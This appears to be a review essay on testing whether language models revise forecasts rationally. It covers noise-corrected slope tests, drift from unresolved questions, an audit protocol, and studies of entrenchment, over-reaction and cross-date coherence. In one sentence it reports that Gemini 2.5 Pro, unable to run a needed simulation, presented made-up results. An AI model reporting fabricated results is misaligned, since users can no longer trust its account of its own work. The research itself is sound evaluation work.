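If a model's stated forecast varies by chance, one that comes out too high today will probably come out lower next time. This creates a negative slope even when the underlying forecasts are perfectly rational. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, derive the size of the bias. If the underlying forecasts have variance $\mathrm{Var}(F)$ across questions and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the estimated slope for a rational forecaster tends to

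$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{\mathrm{Var}(F) + \sigma^2}.$$

If the underlying forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the noise has one of 0.05, the slope is $-0.0025/0.065$, or about −0.04. An auditor with enough questions would wrongly conclude that the model overreacts. But independent noise can't produce a positive slope, so it can't explain a finding of entrenchment.

Noise distorts the comparison of successive revisions more, because the middle forecast enters one revision with a plus sign and the next with a minus sign. If genuine revisions have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the noise is again 0.05, a rational forecaster gets a slope of about −0.17, which is large enough to hide a good deal of slow updating. In the movement test, noise adds $2\sigma^2$ to the apparent excess at every revision, or 0.005 here. Over 100 weekly revisions this adds up to 0.5, twice the total movement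 expected between opening and resolution for a question that starts at 50%.

One remedy is to ask each question several times on each date, in separate sessions, and average the answers. Averaging five answers cuts the noise variance to a fifth and shrinks the false slope from −0.04 to about −0.008.

Repeated answers also let the auditor remove the bias rather than just reduce it. All three tests multiply a revision by something known beforehand, and the bias arises because the same noisy answer goes into both. The auditor can split each date's answers into two halves, compute the revision from one half, and use the other half for the earlier forecast (or the previous revision, or the $2p-1$ of the movement test). If the noise averages zero and is independent between the halves, it no longer biases the result. Two dates are enough for the slope and movement tests.

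Akke and colleagues use a different remedy for the slope. They take the forecast from one date further back as an *instrument*, a variable related to the earlier forecast but not to its noise, and calculate

$$\tilde{b} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta_{t+1}, F_{t-1})}{\mathrm{Cov}(F_t, F_{t-1})}.$$

In 300 simulated runs of a rational agent with added noise, the uncorrected slope was −0.035, close to the −0.040 that the theory predicted, and the corrected slope was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. The method needs forecasts from three dates and assumes that noise on different dates is unrelated, but it can handle chance effects that all of one day's answers share, such as the order of the articles in the prompt. Neither remedy is exact near 0% or 100%, where noise can push a forecast in only one direction.

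Augenblick and Rabin question whether an auditor should always remove noise, because someone whose actual beliefs fluctuate at random isn't rational. Someone who asks a language model for a single forecast also gets the noise in it, so it makes sense to report the size of the noise alongside the corrected results.

### False drift from unresolved questions

A correct forecast that an event will happen by a fixed deadline falls as time passes without the event. If an event has a 50% chance of happening within ten years, at a steady yearly rate, the forecast should fall to $1 - 0.5^{9/10}$, or 46.4%, after one year without it. There is also a $1 - 0.5^{1/10}$, or 6.7%, chance that the event happens in that first year and the forecast rises to 100%, so the average forecast after one year is still 50%.

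With 200 unrelated questions like this, about 13 forecasts will have jumped by 50 points after a year, and about 187 will have fallen by 3.6. An auditor who asks again only about questions still open will drop the 13 and find that every remaining forecast has fallen. The model seems to have started too high, though it made no mistake. The following year the open forecasts fall by another 3.8 points, which can also look like slow updating.

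Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, encountered this effect while looking for insider trading on Polymarket, another prediction market. The study examined bets of the form "will this happen by that date?" in which the event did happen, and scored each by the price's move before the event as a share of its total move from opening to resolution. The scores were typically negative, meaning that prices had drifted away from the eventual answer. Subtracting the decline expected while nothing happens changed the median from −0.21 to −0.02 for formal regulatory decisions after 2024, but left it at about −0.8 for regulatory announcements, so the passage of time does not explain all of the drift. The evidence is thin, because only 88 of 12,708 markets yielded a score, and only 12 of those scores were stable when the assumed time of the event shifted slightly.

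The solution is to keep resolved questions in the table and enter each outcome as the last forecast, 100% for "yes" and 0% for "no". When the events are rare and none has happened yet, hundreds of small declines still look like overwhelming evidence of a fault. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the movement test only if the squared revisions add up to at least 3. A revision of five percentage points contributes 0.0025, so it takes 1,200 of them to reach 3, which is a serious obstacle for slow questions.

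### Questions that depend on the same news

An unexpected interest-rate rise can shift the forecasts for house prices, unemployment and the next election all at once. If any two revisions in a set of $n$ have a correlation of $r$, their average is only as precise as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. For 200 questions and a correlation of just 0.1, that is fewer than 10. With revisions that typically measure ten points, the standard error of the average is then about 3.2 points instead of the 0.7 that the usual formula gives.

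Augenblick and Rabin allow for this by grouping the human forecasts by person and by event when they calculate margins of error. Akke and colleagues resample whole experimental runs rather than single forecasts. An auditor can likewise sort questions into groups that share news and resample the groups. But no calculation helps if one shock affects every group, so it is better to spread the forecasts over many starting dates.

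Including the opposite of each question in the table also adds no information. If the forecasts for an event and its opposite always add up to 100%, their revisions cancel, so the average revision is zero however badly the model updates.

### Later information in the earlier forecast

In pastcasting, a model's training data may already contain information that the model is supposed to receive only at the second date. If the data include the outcome, both forecasts may be close to the truth and hardly differ, so the model passes without having updated on anything. If the first forecast reflects a partly memorized outcome and the second follows the more cautious articles in its prompt, the forecast moves back toward the middle, and the auditor mistakes this for an overreaction.

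He and colleagues guard against this by choosing questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cut-off, the date at which its training data end. For a temporal check, the first forecast date should also come after the cut-off. Suppose the data end in March, the forecast dates are January and June, and the question resolves in September. The training data can't contain the outcome, but they may include news from February and March that the model could use in its "January" forecast. Search tools need a date limit as well, and the auditor should check the text of the articles, because a page with an old date may contain a later correction or a link to a newer headline.

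### An audit protocol

1. Before collecting any forecasts, write down the questions, their resolution criteria, the forecast dates, the tests and the subgroups. With 20 subgroup tests at the usual 5% threshold, one false alarm is expected by chance. Decide also how large a fault would matter, since a huge record can make a slope of 0.01 statistically significant.
2. Fix the model version, the instructions and the tools. Choose dates after the knowledge cut-off, and keep the earlier articles in the later prompts.
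3. Ask each question at least four times per date in separate sessions, and save every answer so that the halves can be split later.
4. Enter outcomes as questions resolve. List the questions that were cancelled or proved ambiguous, with the reason for each, so that a reader can see whether their removal favours the model.
5. Report the average revision, the slope and constant against the earlier forecast, the slope between successive revisions, and the ratio of movement to the fall in uncertainty. Give each with and without the noise correction, and calculate margins of error by resampling groups of related questions.
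6. Repeat the tests for the subgroups chosen in advance, such as forecasts above and below 50%, or months with weak and strong news.
7. Once enough questions have resolved, fit a line that predicts the outcomes from the first forecasts. According to the survey *Forecasting* (2020), an efficient forecaster should get a constant of zero and a slope of one. A model whose forecasts agree with each other but not with events can pass every earlier step and fail this one.

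## How do language models revise their forecasts in practice?

None of the studies below follows that whole protocol. In some, the model gets only more time to reason between its earlier and later forecasts; in others, it gets news or the results of experiments. The errors differ in direction across these three situations.

### More reasoning but no new evidence

He and colleagues had six models reason about forecasting questions from the websites Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a machine-learning conference accepted a given paper. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. Each model either wrote out its reasoning before answering (*chain of thought*) or debated a copy of itself. A separate GPT-4o "judge" rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly each step of the reasoning favoured the answer.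 The researchers then computed the slope of the change in rating against the earlier rating.

They used three prompt conditions: no system prompt, a prompt to think critically, and a prompt to stick to the initial view. With six models, this gives 18 slopes for each type of question and each way of reasoning:

| Questions | Chain of thought: average slope | Positive slopes | Debate: average slope | Positive slopes |
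|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.04 | 18 of 18 | −0.01 | 6 of 18 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.10 | 18 of 18 | 0.07 | 17 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.06 | 15 of 18 | 0.14 | 18 of 18 |

With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 slopes are positive, so the models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. The average slope for forecasting is 0.037 per reasoning step. At that rate, the gap between a forecast of 20% and one of 80% would grow from 60 points to about 72 after five steps, even though the model had learned nothing new.

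He and colleagues give averages of 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView and 0.086 for paper review. The paper review figure matches the average absolute value of the 18 slopes. Three of the slopes are negative, and the average with signs included is 0.057. Oddly, all three came from the prompt that told models to stick to their initial view.

In forecasting, the prompts worked more as expected. The average chain-of-thought slope was 0.062 with the prompt to stick to the initial view, 0.031 without a system prompt and 0.018 with the prompt to think critically. Debate did better, with none of its 18 forecasting slopes differing significantly from zero. But it also produced the steepest slopes of all on paper review, so it does not help in every domain.

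The slopes depend on the judge's ratings. These correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human raters, who each rated fewer than 200 statements, and at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of other models. If part of that disagreement is independent noise, the true slopes are larger than the reported ones, because such noise lowers the measured slope. Written arguments also often open tentatively and close firmly, and a judge could mistake that change of tone for a change of forecast. Human raters might make the same mistake, so their agreement with the judge doesn't rule this out.

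A positive slope also doesn't establish which forecast is at fault. The model may have ended up too confident, or it may have started too cautiously and then reasoned its way to a better answer. He and colleagues compared slopes with accuracy and found that steeper slopes, of either sign, were associated with worse Brier scores. For chain-of-thought forecasting, a slope of zero corresponded to a score just under 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 to a score above 0.25. This favours the overconfidence explanation, but it also shows how weak these forecasters were, since answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

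Each point in that comparison is one combination of model, prompt and way of reasoning, tested on more than 100 questions. He and his colleagues at one point call the link causal, although their evidence is a set of regressions that control for model, prompt and question type. In their results section, they also claim the link with accuracy for paper review, but in their limitations section they acknowledge that they did not demonstrate it. They did not test how the models respond to new outside evidence, and the models are now several generations old.

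A model's own words can also shift its probabilities even when they contain no argument. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with all the previous answers in the context. They read the probability of each option directly from the model's output, so they needed no judge. Under the martingale property, the probabilities may change after each answer, but not on average. In an example with Llama, the average drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

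Kim and colleagues tried two remedies for the drift. The first was to get a few "seed" answers by asking the question in the normal way, then put them in the prompt. The second was to train the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones. Both reduced the drift, and combining them reduced it most.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from undoing harm that repeated answering had caused. On one benchmark, Llama got 78% of questions right when asked once, 50% with repeated answering, and 78% again with five seed answers. Calibration didn't improve consistently. On the same benchmark, the seed answers raised the calibration error from 0.13 to 0.20, and adding the training cut it to 0.07. On another benchmark, the seed answers lowered the error and the training raised it again. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't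 make a model well calibrated.

These were quiz questions with known answers, not forecasts. Still, the drift is a reason for caution about leaving a model's previous forecasts in the prompt during an audit, since they may influence its next forecast even though they are not evidence.

### News

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) compared how language models and human forecasters revise their forecasts. Their test, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a news article. The model makes one forecast without news, as of the day the question was posted, and another with a short excerpt from the article, as of the day the article appeared. The benchmark for a good revision is the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast between those two dates. The models tested were three small versions of DeepSeek-R1, with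 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and three ordinary models of the same sizes.

The models did poorly on direction. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos classed each revision as up, down or unchanged, and the models matched the crowd in only 21% to 35% of cases. Guessing at random among the three labels would match it in 33%. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the models as often tracking the right direction. This fits a second experiment somewhat better, in which the models only had to name the direction, without stating probabilities. The best model then matched the crowd 49% of the time.

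The revisions were also the wrong size, typically differing from the crowd's by about 16 percentage points. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos conclude that the models react far too little. However, their main measure of size is a squared error, which penalizes revisions that are too large or too small alike. The experiment on direction supports their conclusion better, because the two larger models chose "unchanged" too readily. The smallest model often answered "up" when the crowd had moved down or not at all, so its errors looked more like random over-reaction.

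Two features of the design may make the models look worse than they are. The models had to state probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, but even a tiny change in the crowd's forecast counted as a move. If the crowd went from 40% to 43%, a model could only move by about ten points or leave its forecast unchanged, and leaving it unchanged counted as an error. The crowd had also seen everything published between the two dates, while the model had seen only one excerpt, so the model should usually have moved less.

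Yuan, Ding and Vlachos partly dealt with the second problem by giving the DeepSeek models all the collected news items in order. Agreement on direction then fell from 35% to 32% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 34% to 30% for the 8-billion-parameter model. This complicates the earlier advice to keep old articles in later prompts, because a small model may handle the longer prompt badly, and the resulting errors will look like faulty revision in the audit.

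Larger models that search the web can gather far more than one excerpt. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) built an agent that pauses its research from time to time to write a *belief state*. This contains its current probabilities, the evidence so far, a record of its searches and a list of what to look up next. The software then deletes the web pages from the agent's context, and the agent continues with only the question and the belief state. The trained versions did this about four times per question, so each research session produces a short series of explicit forecasts of the same event.

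The Brier scores generally improved from the first belief state to the last. A rational forecaster gathering information should improve in the same way, as in the poll example. But an agent whose first forecasts were always too close to 50% would improve too, and its revisions would be easy to predict. An auditor could tell the two apart by applying the slope tests to the belief states, which already contain the necessary probabilities.

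Chai and colleagues also checked 150 research sessions by frontier agents on 30 open Polymarket questions. The faults they found included probability changes without enough evidence. The agents predicted the right outcome about as often in sessions with such faults as in sessions without them. A developer who looks only at outcomes could therefore reward an agent for unjustified revisions.

The final forecasts of some agents were overconfident. On 126 Polymarket questions, Qwen3.6, a model with 35 billion parameters, gave one side a probability above 80% in 42% of its forecasts, and that side won only 77% of the time. GPT-5.5 went above 80% in 34% of its forecasts, and the favored side won 79% of the time. When Polymarket's own prices were above 80% for one side, that side won 95% of the time. If the outcome counts as the last forecast in the series, the agents' most confident forecasts fell,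 on average, at the final step, which is a predictable revision. However, with about 50 such forecasts per agent, the margin of error is 11 or 12 points.

### Results from experiments

Akke and colleagues tested newer models than He and colleagues did: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. The models had to find the best combination of options in a biochemical experiment, such as the base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature for a reaction. In each of ten rounds, the model proposed three to ten experiments and received the measured results from a published dataset. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, read the tested model's reasoning in each round and estimated the probability that model gave each option of belonging to the best combination. This is a temporal check in the full sense, because the best combination is fixed and new data arrive every round.

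Akke and colleagues applied noise-corrected versions of the slope and movement tests to 13,484 pieces of reasoning. The slope was negative and movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty in every round. Both results mean that the models over-reacted to new data. The pattern was similar for all five models and all six datasets in this part of the analysis. Probabilities moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as in a typical later round.

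Prior knowledge of chemistry made little difference to this pattern. The models over-reacted when the prompt gave the real chemical names, when it replaced most names with generic labels but kept available chemical properties, and when it disguised the task as a choice among things like cars, animals and trees.

Akke and colleagues also inferred each model's probabilities from the experiments it proposed. These correlated at 0.76 with the judge's estimates and led to the same conclusion. The agreement is reassuring but not decisive, because a good experimenter sometimes tries an option that it considers unlikely to be best. The judge also rated options one at a time, so the analysis misses any belief that a solvent works well only with a particular ligand.

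Models could over-react because they do the arithmetic badly or because they misjudge how strong the evidence is. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) removed the need for judgement by inventing a world with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and telling the model how probable each result was for each class. The correct forecast after every experiment could therefore be calculated.

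By the end, models that answered without reasoning gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian calculator that chose its own experiments. With reasoning switched on, recent models (two versions of Gemma 4 and the same Qwen3.6 model that Chai and colleagues used) came close to the exact answer. In a harder version of the task, which has no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that it needed a simulation but could not run one, and it reported made-up results. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and did about as well as the Bayesian calculator.

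Recent models can therefore do the arithmetic of updating when they are told how strong the evidence is, but newspaper articles and laboratory results don't come with that information. Qwen3.6 handled the invented proteins well but was overconfident about real events on Polymarket, which suggests that the difficulty is in judging evidence. The comparison is imperfect because the Polymarket task also required the model to find its evidence on the web.

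### When do models entrench, and when do they over-react?

The studies found systematic errors in how models revise their forecasts, but the direction of the errors differed. When models only reasoned for longer, their forecasts usually moved further in the direction they already leaned. Models given experimental results over-reacted to them. Small models given news often failed to move with the crowd, and only these models showed evidence of under-reaction.

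Akke and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the one from He and colleagues to the presence of new data. Models may give too much weight to whatever is in their context, which could explain both results. A model would then overweight its own opening argument when it has no new evidence, and the latest results after an experiment. This fits Akke and colleagues' finding that agents chose more varied experiments once the list of past results was removed from the prompt, and Kim and colleagues' finding that a model's own answers were enough to shift its probabilities. EvolveCast fits less well, because the larger models it tested tended not to change their forecasts even with the news in context. Even these models may have been too small to use the news.

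The age of the models could also explain the difference. He and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, Akke and colleagues tested models from late 2025 and 2026, and no model appears in both studies. To separate the two explanations, a tester could give one current model the same forecasting questions twice, once with only more time to reason and once with new data. If the slope is positive in the first condition and negative in the second, the new data matter. If it is negative in both, the entrenchment that He and colleagues found may have been a feature of older models.

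## Do an AI's forecasts for different dates fit together?

The studies in the previous section all compared an earlier forecast with a later one. A tester can also ask a model on a single day about several target dates and check whether the answers are consistent with each other. This test of cross-date coherence doesn't require outcomes or new information.

### Where the rules apply

The probability that an event has happened by a given date can't fall as that date moves later. A running total, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, can't fall either, and sporting records can't get worse unless officials annul them. Because these orderings hold in every possible future, they also apply to the model's average estimate, its median and any other percentile.

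The rules cover only things that accumulate. A forecaster can consistently say that a recession is more likely to begin in 2030 than in 2035, or that a share price is more likely to be above $100 on the last day of 2030 than on the last day of 2035. Paleka and colleagues had a language model write forecasting questions and instructed it that a question about an event "by" a certain month had to cover the whole period until then, while a question about an event "in" that month covered the month alone. "By 2030" can mean before the year starts or before it ends, so a tester should state the exact day. Here it means before 1 January 2030.

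### The chance in each interval

Two "by" forecasts imply a third. If $F_0(s)$ is today's forecast that the event happens by an earlier date $s$, and $F_0(T)$ is today's forecast for a later date $T$, the chance that it happens between them is $F_0(T) - F_0(s)$. If the event has not happened by $s$, the chance that it still happens by $T$ is

$$\frac{F_0(T) - F_0(s)}{1 - F_0(s)}.$$

Suppose that in October 2026 a model gives an event a 30% chance by 2030 and a 31% chance by 2035. The later date has the higher probability, as it should, and no bettor could make a guaranteed profit from the two forecasts. But they imply that if the event has not happened by 2030, it has only a $0.01/0.70$, or 1.4%, chance of happening in the next five years. Assuming a steady rate within each period, the chance drops from about 10% a year before 2030 to about 0.3% a year afterwards. If the first rate continued,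 the forecast for 2035 would be about 60%.

Some events do behave like this. A law may depend on a referendum in 2028 and have little chance of passing if the referendum fails. The rate can also fall because the event may be impossible, and each year without it makes that more likely. But to get 30% and 31% this way, the model would have to assign about a 31% chance that the event is possible and, if it is, a 65% chance that it happens in any given year, and few slow-moving events fit that description.

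If a forecast probability falls as the deadline moves later, a tester should therefore count it as an error, whatever the subject. An implausible forecast for the interval between two deadlines is only a reason to ask the model what changes it forecasts for 2030.

### Older and newer models

The first measurements of cross-date coherence in language models are now out of date. Fluri and colleagues wrote 50 questions about sports records, the number of people who achieve some feat, and running totals such as new medicines approved in the United States. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for estimates for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040, and took the median of several runs to reduce noise.

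Fluri and colleagues scored each set of five answers as $(1-\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the years and the forecasts. The score is 0 if the forecasts are in the right order and 1 if they are exactly reversed. Swapping two neighbouring forecasts gives 0.05. If the forecast total for 2040 is the lowest of the five and the others are in order, the score is 0.5. They called a violation "strong" if it scored above 0.2. GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 21 of the 50 questions (42%) and GPT-4 on 8 (16%).

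These rates leave out milder reversals, which are also errors. The score also ignores the size of a reversal, so a dip of one climber counts the same as a dip of ten thousand. Since the questions asked for quantities, the experiment does not show how the two models would have handled probabilities.

More recent work has tested forecasts of nested events, where one event implies another, as winning by 5% implies winning by 1%. Two deadlines for the same event are nested in the same way. Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write chains of nested events around questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public datasets. They then had GPT-5.1, with web search, forecast each event separately. Forecasts for neighboring events in a chain were out of order by an average of 1.9 percentage points, counting correctly ordered pairs as zero. Averaging ten runs cut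 this to 0.9 points, so much of the problem was variation between runs. A smaller model trained to reconcile the forecasts cut it to 0.3 points.

Filbry and colleagues counted how often violations occurred instead of measuring their size. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 and the older Qwen 2.5 on 30 sets of ForecastBench questions, ten for each of three rules. The first rule was that an event can't be more likely than a broader event that includes it. One question used to test it was whether a Spider-Man film would score at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. The other two rules were that equivalent descriptions of an event must get the same probability, and that the probabilities of a complete set of alternatives must add up to 100%. When each question was asked in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the sets. When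 all the questions in a set were asked in one chat, violations fell to 10% of the sets for Gemini and one set for Gemma.

Together, the two studies suggest that current models still often give an event a higher probability than a broader event that contains it, but usually by small amounts. The studies tested different models, though, and keeping forecasts in order may be easier or harder for deadlines than for vote shares and review scores.

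If a tester asks about 2030 and then 2035 in a single chat, the model can see its first answer and only has to give a higher number for the later date, which takes no foresight. Separate chats show whether two users who ask about different dates will get compatible answers. A single chat is better for getting one set of forecasts to use for planning.

### Stock returns up to ten years away

Andrews and Sarkar provide some evidence on whether forecasts become less coherent as the target date gets further away. They gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about the stock's return on one future trading day. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation on either side. Single ranges and combinations of two or three give 14 events, and the model received each one in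 a separate session. The sample had 100 pairs of a stock and a starting date.

The measure of incoherence is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee for each dollar staked at the model's probabilities. In one especially bad case, the model gave 40.0% and 38.3% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.7% to the two combined, instead of their sum, 78.3%. A bettor who backs the two separate ranges and bets against the combination, with a third of a dollar on each, makes 1.1 cents whatever the stock does. The same measure works for deadlines. If a model gives an event a 35% chance of happening by 2030 but a 30% chance by 2035, betting half a dollar that it won't happen by 2030 and half a dollar that it will happen by 2035 guarantees at least 2.5 cents.

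The average results were:

| Trading day in question | Guaranteed profit per dollar staked | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Next day | 0.21 cents | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Two years ahead | 0.80 cents | 0.64 to 0.99 |
| Five years ahead | 0.70 cents | 0.56 to 0.88 |
| Ten years ahead | 0.77 cents | 0.60 to 0.96 |

Incoherence was almost four times as high for forecasts two years ahead as for next-day forecasts, but it did not grow further at five or ten years. The increase may come from extra text in the long-dated prompts rather than from the longer horizon. This text explained that the question concerned a single day's return and told the model to assume that the stock would still be listed. In other tests by Andrews and Sarkar, adding a remark that the user had drunk coffee that morning raised incoherence for next-day forecasts. Testing a next-day question with equally long instructions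 would help separate the effect of the extra text from that of the horizon.

Stock returns also make it unusually easy to handle forecasts for distant dates. The spread of a stock's possible one-day returns is likely to be fairly similar in two years and in ten, so a model can reuse much the same probabilities. It can't do this for questions about politics or technology.

This experiment checked 14 forecasts about the same day against one another, so it did not test whether forecasts for different dates fit together. A stock's return on one day in 2027 places no logical limit on its return on one day in 2035. Andrews and Sarkar linked dates in a separate experiment on the next few trading days. For example, the probability that tomorrow's return falls in a certain range must equal the probability that the returns on both of the next two days fall in it, plus the probability that only tomorrow's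 does. The guaranteed profit was 0.21 cents higher for sets of questions that contained both parts of such a sum than for sets of the same size that contained only one. Linking dates therefore exposed further contradictions, even between forecasts for days only one day apart and even though this model was the most coherent of the 15 they compared on next-day questions.

### Does the form of the deadline change the answer?

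The closest evidence is about decisions rather than forecasts. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares how often 30 models preferred a long-term option at different stated time horizons. Claude models chose it in at most 3% of cases at every horizon under ten years, but in 99% at ten years. They seem to have treated "ten years" as a label for the long term instead of weighing what could be achieved in that time.

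If a forecaster treated round numbers in the same way, the jump would appear in the chances its forecasts imply for each interval. Forecasts of 20% within nine years and 60% within ten are in the right order, but they imply a 50% chance that the event happens in the tenth year if it has not happened by then.

Prompt format can matter too, at least for small models. *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* (2025) tested how models with 3 to 8 billion parameters handled time limits on actions. Some appeared perfectly accurate with one prompt format, but their accuracy fell by 30 to 60 percentage points when the format changed. Others recommended acting even after the time had run out.

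A tester can look for similar effects in forecasts by asking for the same probability in different forms. If a model gives an event a 30% chance by 2030 and 45% by 2035, it should give 15% when asked separately whether the event will happen between the start of 2030 and the end of 2034. If asked to suppose that 2030 has arrived without the event, it should give $0.15/0.70$, or about 21%, for the event happening by 2035. Its forecast should also be the same whether the deadline is stated as "within ten years" or as the equivalent calendar date.

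### Comparing a later forecast with the implied path

Cross-date forecasts also help with temporal checks, because they specify how a forecast should fall if the event doesn't happen. Let $F_1(T)$ be the forecast for the deadline $T$ that the model will make at the earlier date $s$. If the event has happened by then, $F_1(T)$ will be 100%. The martingale property therefore splits today's forecast into two parts:

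$$F_0(T) = F_0(s) \times 1 + \big(1 - F_0(s)\big)\,\mathbb{E}_0[F_1(T) \mid \text{no event by } s]$$

Rearranging gives the earlier formula for the chance that remains:

$$\mathbb{E}_0[F_1(T) \mid \text{no event by } s] = \frac{F_0(T) - F_0(s)}{1 - F_0(s)}$$

So if the event has not happened by $s$, the model's later forecast should on average equal this number. Repeating the calculation for several values of $s$ gives a path of expected forecasts.

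Take the 30% chance that Cavendish bananas fall below half of global exports before 2035. The right forecast in October 2027, if it hasn't happened by then, depends on how much of the 30% the model assigned to the first year:

| Forecast in October 2026 for the first year | Implied forecast in October 2027 for 2035, if nothing has happened |
|---|---|
| 1% | 29.3% |
| 4% | 27.1% |
| 15% | 17.6% |

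A later forecast of 27% is almost exactly on the path in the second case. In the third case, it is more than nine points above the path, so the model should be able to cite news during the year that made the event more likely. A model that repeats 30% is above the path in all three cases, even though its forecast hasn't changed.

Other news also arrives during the year, so forecasts on a single question can depart from the path as long as the departures average zero over many unrelated questions. Because the path already includes the expected fall, an auditor can use questions that are still open without finding the false drift described earlier. This is especially useful for rare events, since a small sample may contain none.

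Without the model's own forecasts for intermediate dates, an auditor has to assume how the probability changes over time. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) does this for Polymarket bets with deadlines by assuming a constant rate for each category of event, such as military action or regulatory decisions. A constant rate would be a poor guide to a law that depends on a referendum in 2028, but a model's own forecasts can account for the date of the vote.

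The model's path can be wrong. If 200 unrelated questions each have a 4% forecast for the first year, about 8 of the events should happen in that year. If 30 happen, the first-year forecasts were too low, and the path built on them is no longer a fair way to judge the later forecasts. If about 8 happen but the forecasts on open questions average 33% instead of 27%, the error is in either the original or the later forecasts for 2035.

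Questions that resolve early can also bias the scores. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening before 2035. By 2030, some will have happened and their questions will have resolved "yes", but hardly any can have resolved "no", because the other events still have time to happen. Anyone who scores only the resolved questions will conclude that 30% was far too low. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) demonstrates this with a simulated forecaster that assigns the exact probabilities to 100,000 events. Its forecasts match the observed frequencies only once every deadline has passed. Forecasts for several dates avoid the problem, because in 2030 a tester can score all the "by 2030" forecasts, whether or not the events have happened, and score the 2035 forecasts later.

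## Does the requirement extend to value judgements?

People who ask an AI model how good something is may want an estimate of results, such as how likely a chess position is to lead to a win, or a judgement of whether an act or policy is good. The martingale property applies to estimates of results as it does to other forecasts. It applies to judgements of good and bad only if they change because the judge has learned something, not because the judge now wants something else.

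### Estimating a result

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays better than any human, rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), with 0 for a draw. The rating is the expected result of the game if both sides play their best moves, so it is a forecast of a quantity. If the chance of a draw stays the same, a change of 0.1 in the rating corresponds to a change of five percentage points in the chance of winning.

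Fluri and colleagues tested Leela on 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. One test used forced moves, where only one move is legal. Playing a forced move gives the engine almost no new information, because its search already had to go through that move. Leela's rating of the position still changed by more than 0.1 in 0.4% of positions. In another test, the engine played its own recommended move. This shouldn't change the rating much either, because the rating already assumes the best move, but it changed by more than 0.1 in 2.6% of positions. In one of them, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, recommended a rook move, and gave Black no chance once the rook had moved. The move was a blunder that allowed White to checkmate.

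More search makes Leela more consistent. The table shows how often its recommended move changed the rating by more than a given amount:

| Positions searched per rating | More than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| 400 (the standard setting) | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% |

Eight times as much search as in the standard setting reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold.

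Not all of these changes are errors. After the recommended move, the engine can look further along the line it chose, so it may have new information. Fluri and colleagues allow for changes of about $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of turns left in the game, but this is probably too strict. A rational forecaster's squared revisions should add up, on average, to the variance of the result. If that variance is 0.5 and 100 turns remain, the squared revisions average 0.005, so a typical revision is about 0.07, compared with the 0.01 that $1/N$ allows. Large changes after forced moves are better evidence of a fault. Fluri and colleagues also counted rises and falls together, so their figures don't show whether Leela's ratings tended to rise or fall, which is what a martingale test measures.

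They found similar failures in Stockfish, another leading engine. A version with an older, hand-written formula for rating positions was more consistent overall than the version with a neural network, but it searched about fifty times as many positions to reach the same playing strength. When both versions searched the same number of positions, the older one was about as inconsistent or worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a replication that tested whether Stockfish rates equivalent versions of a position alike. The engine was much more consistent with deeper searches and positions from real games.

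The same reasoning applies outside games, for example to an estimate of how many deaths a vaccination programme will prevent over a fixed ten-year period.

### When a later judgement deserves deference

Whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre is a different kind of question. Traffic data bear on it, but so does the importance of fairness to poorer drivers. Let $G$ be how good the charge is by some fixed standard, and let the model's judgement at time $t$ be its expectation of $G$:

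$$J_t = \mathbb{E}_t[G]$$

The proof for forecasts then applies unchanged, and $J_0 = \mathbb{E}_0[J_1]$. A model may be unsure about an empirical question, such as whether the charge would reduce traffic, or a moral one, such as how much unfairness matters. If it expects a pilot scheme or a philosophical argument to raise its judgement by ten points on average, it should raise the judgement now.

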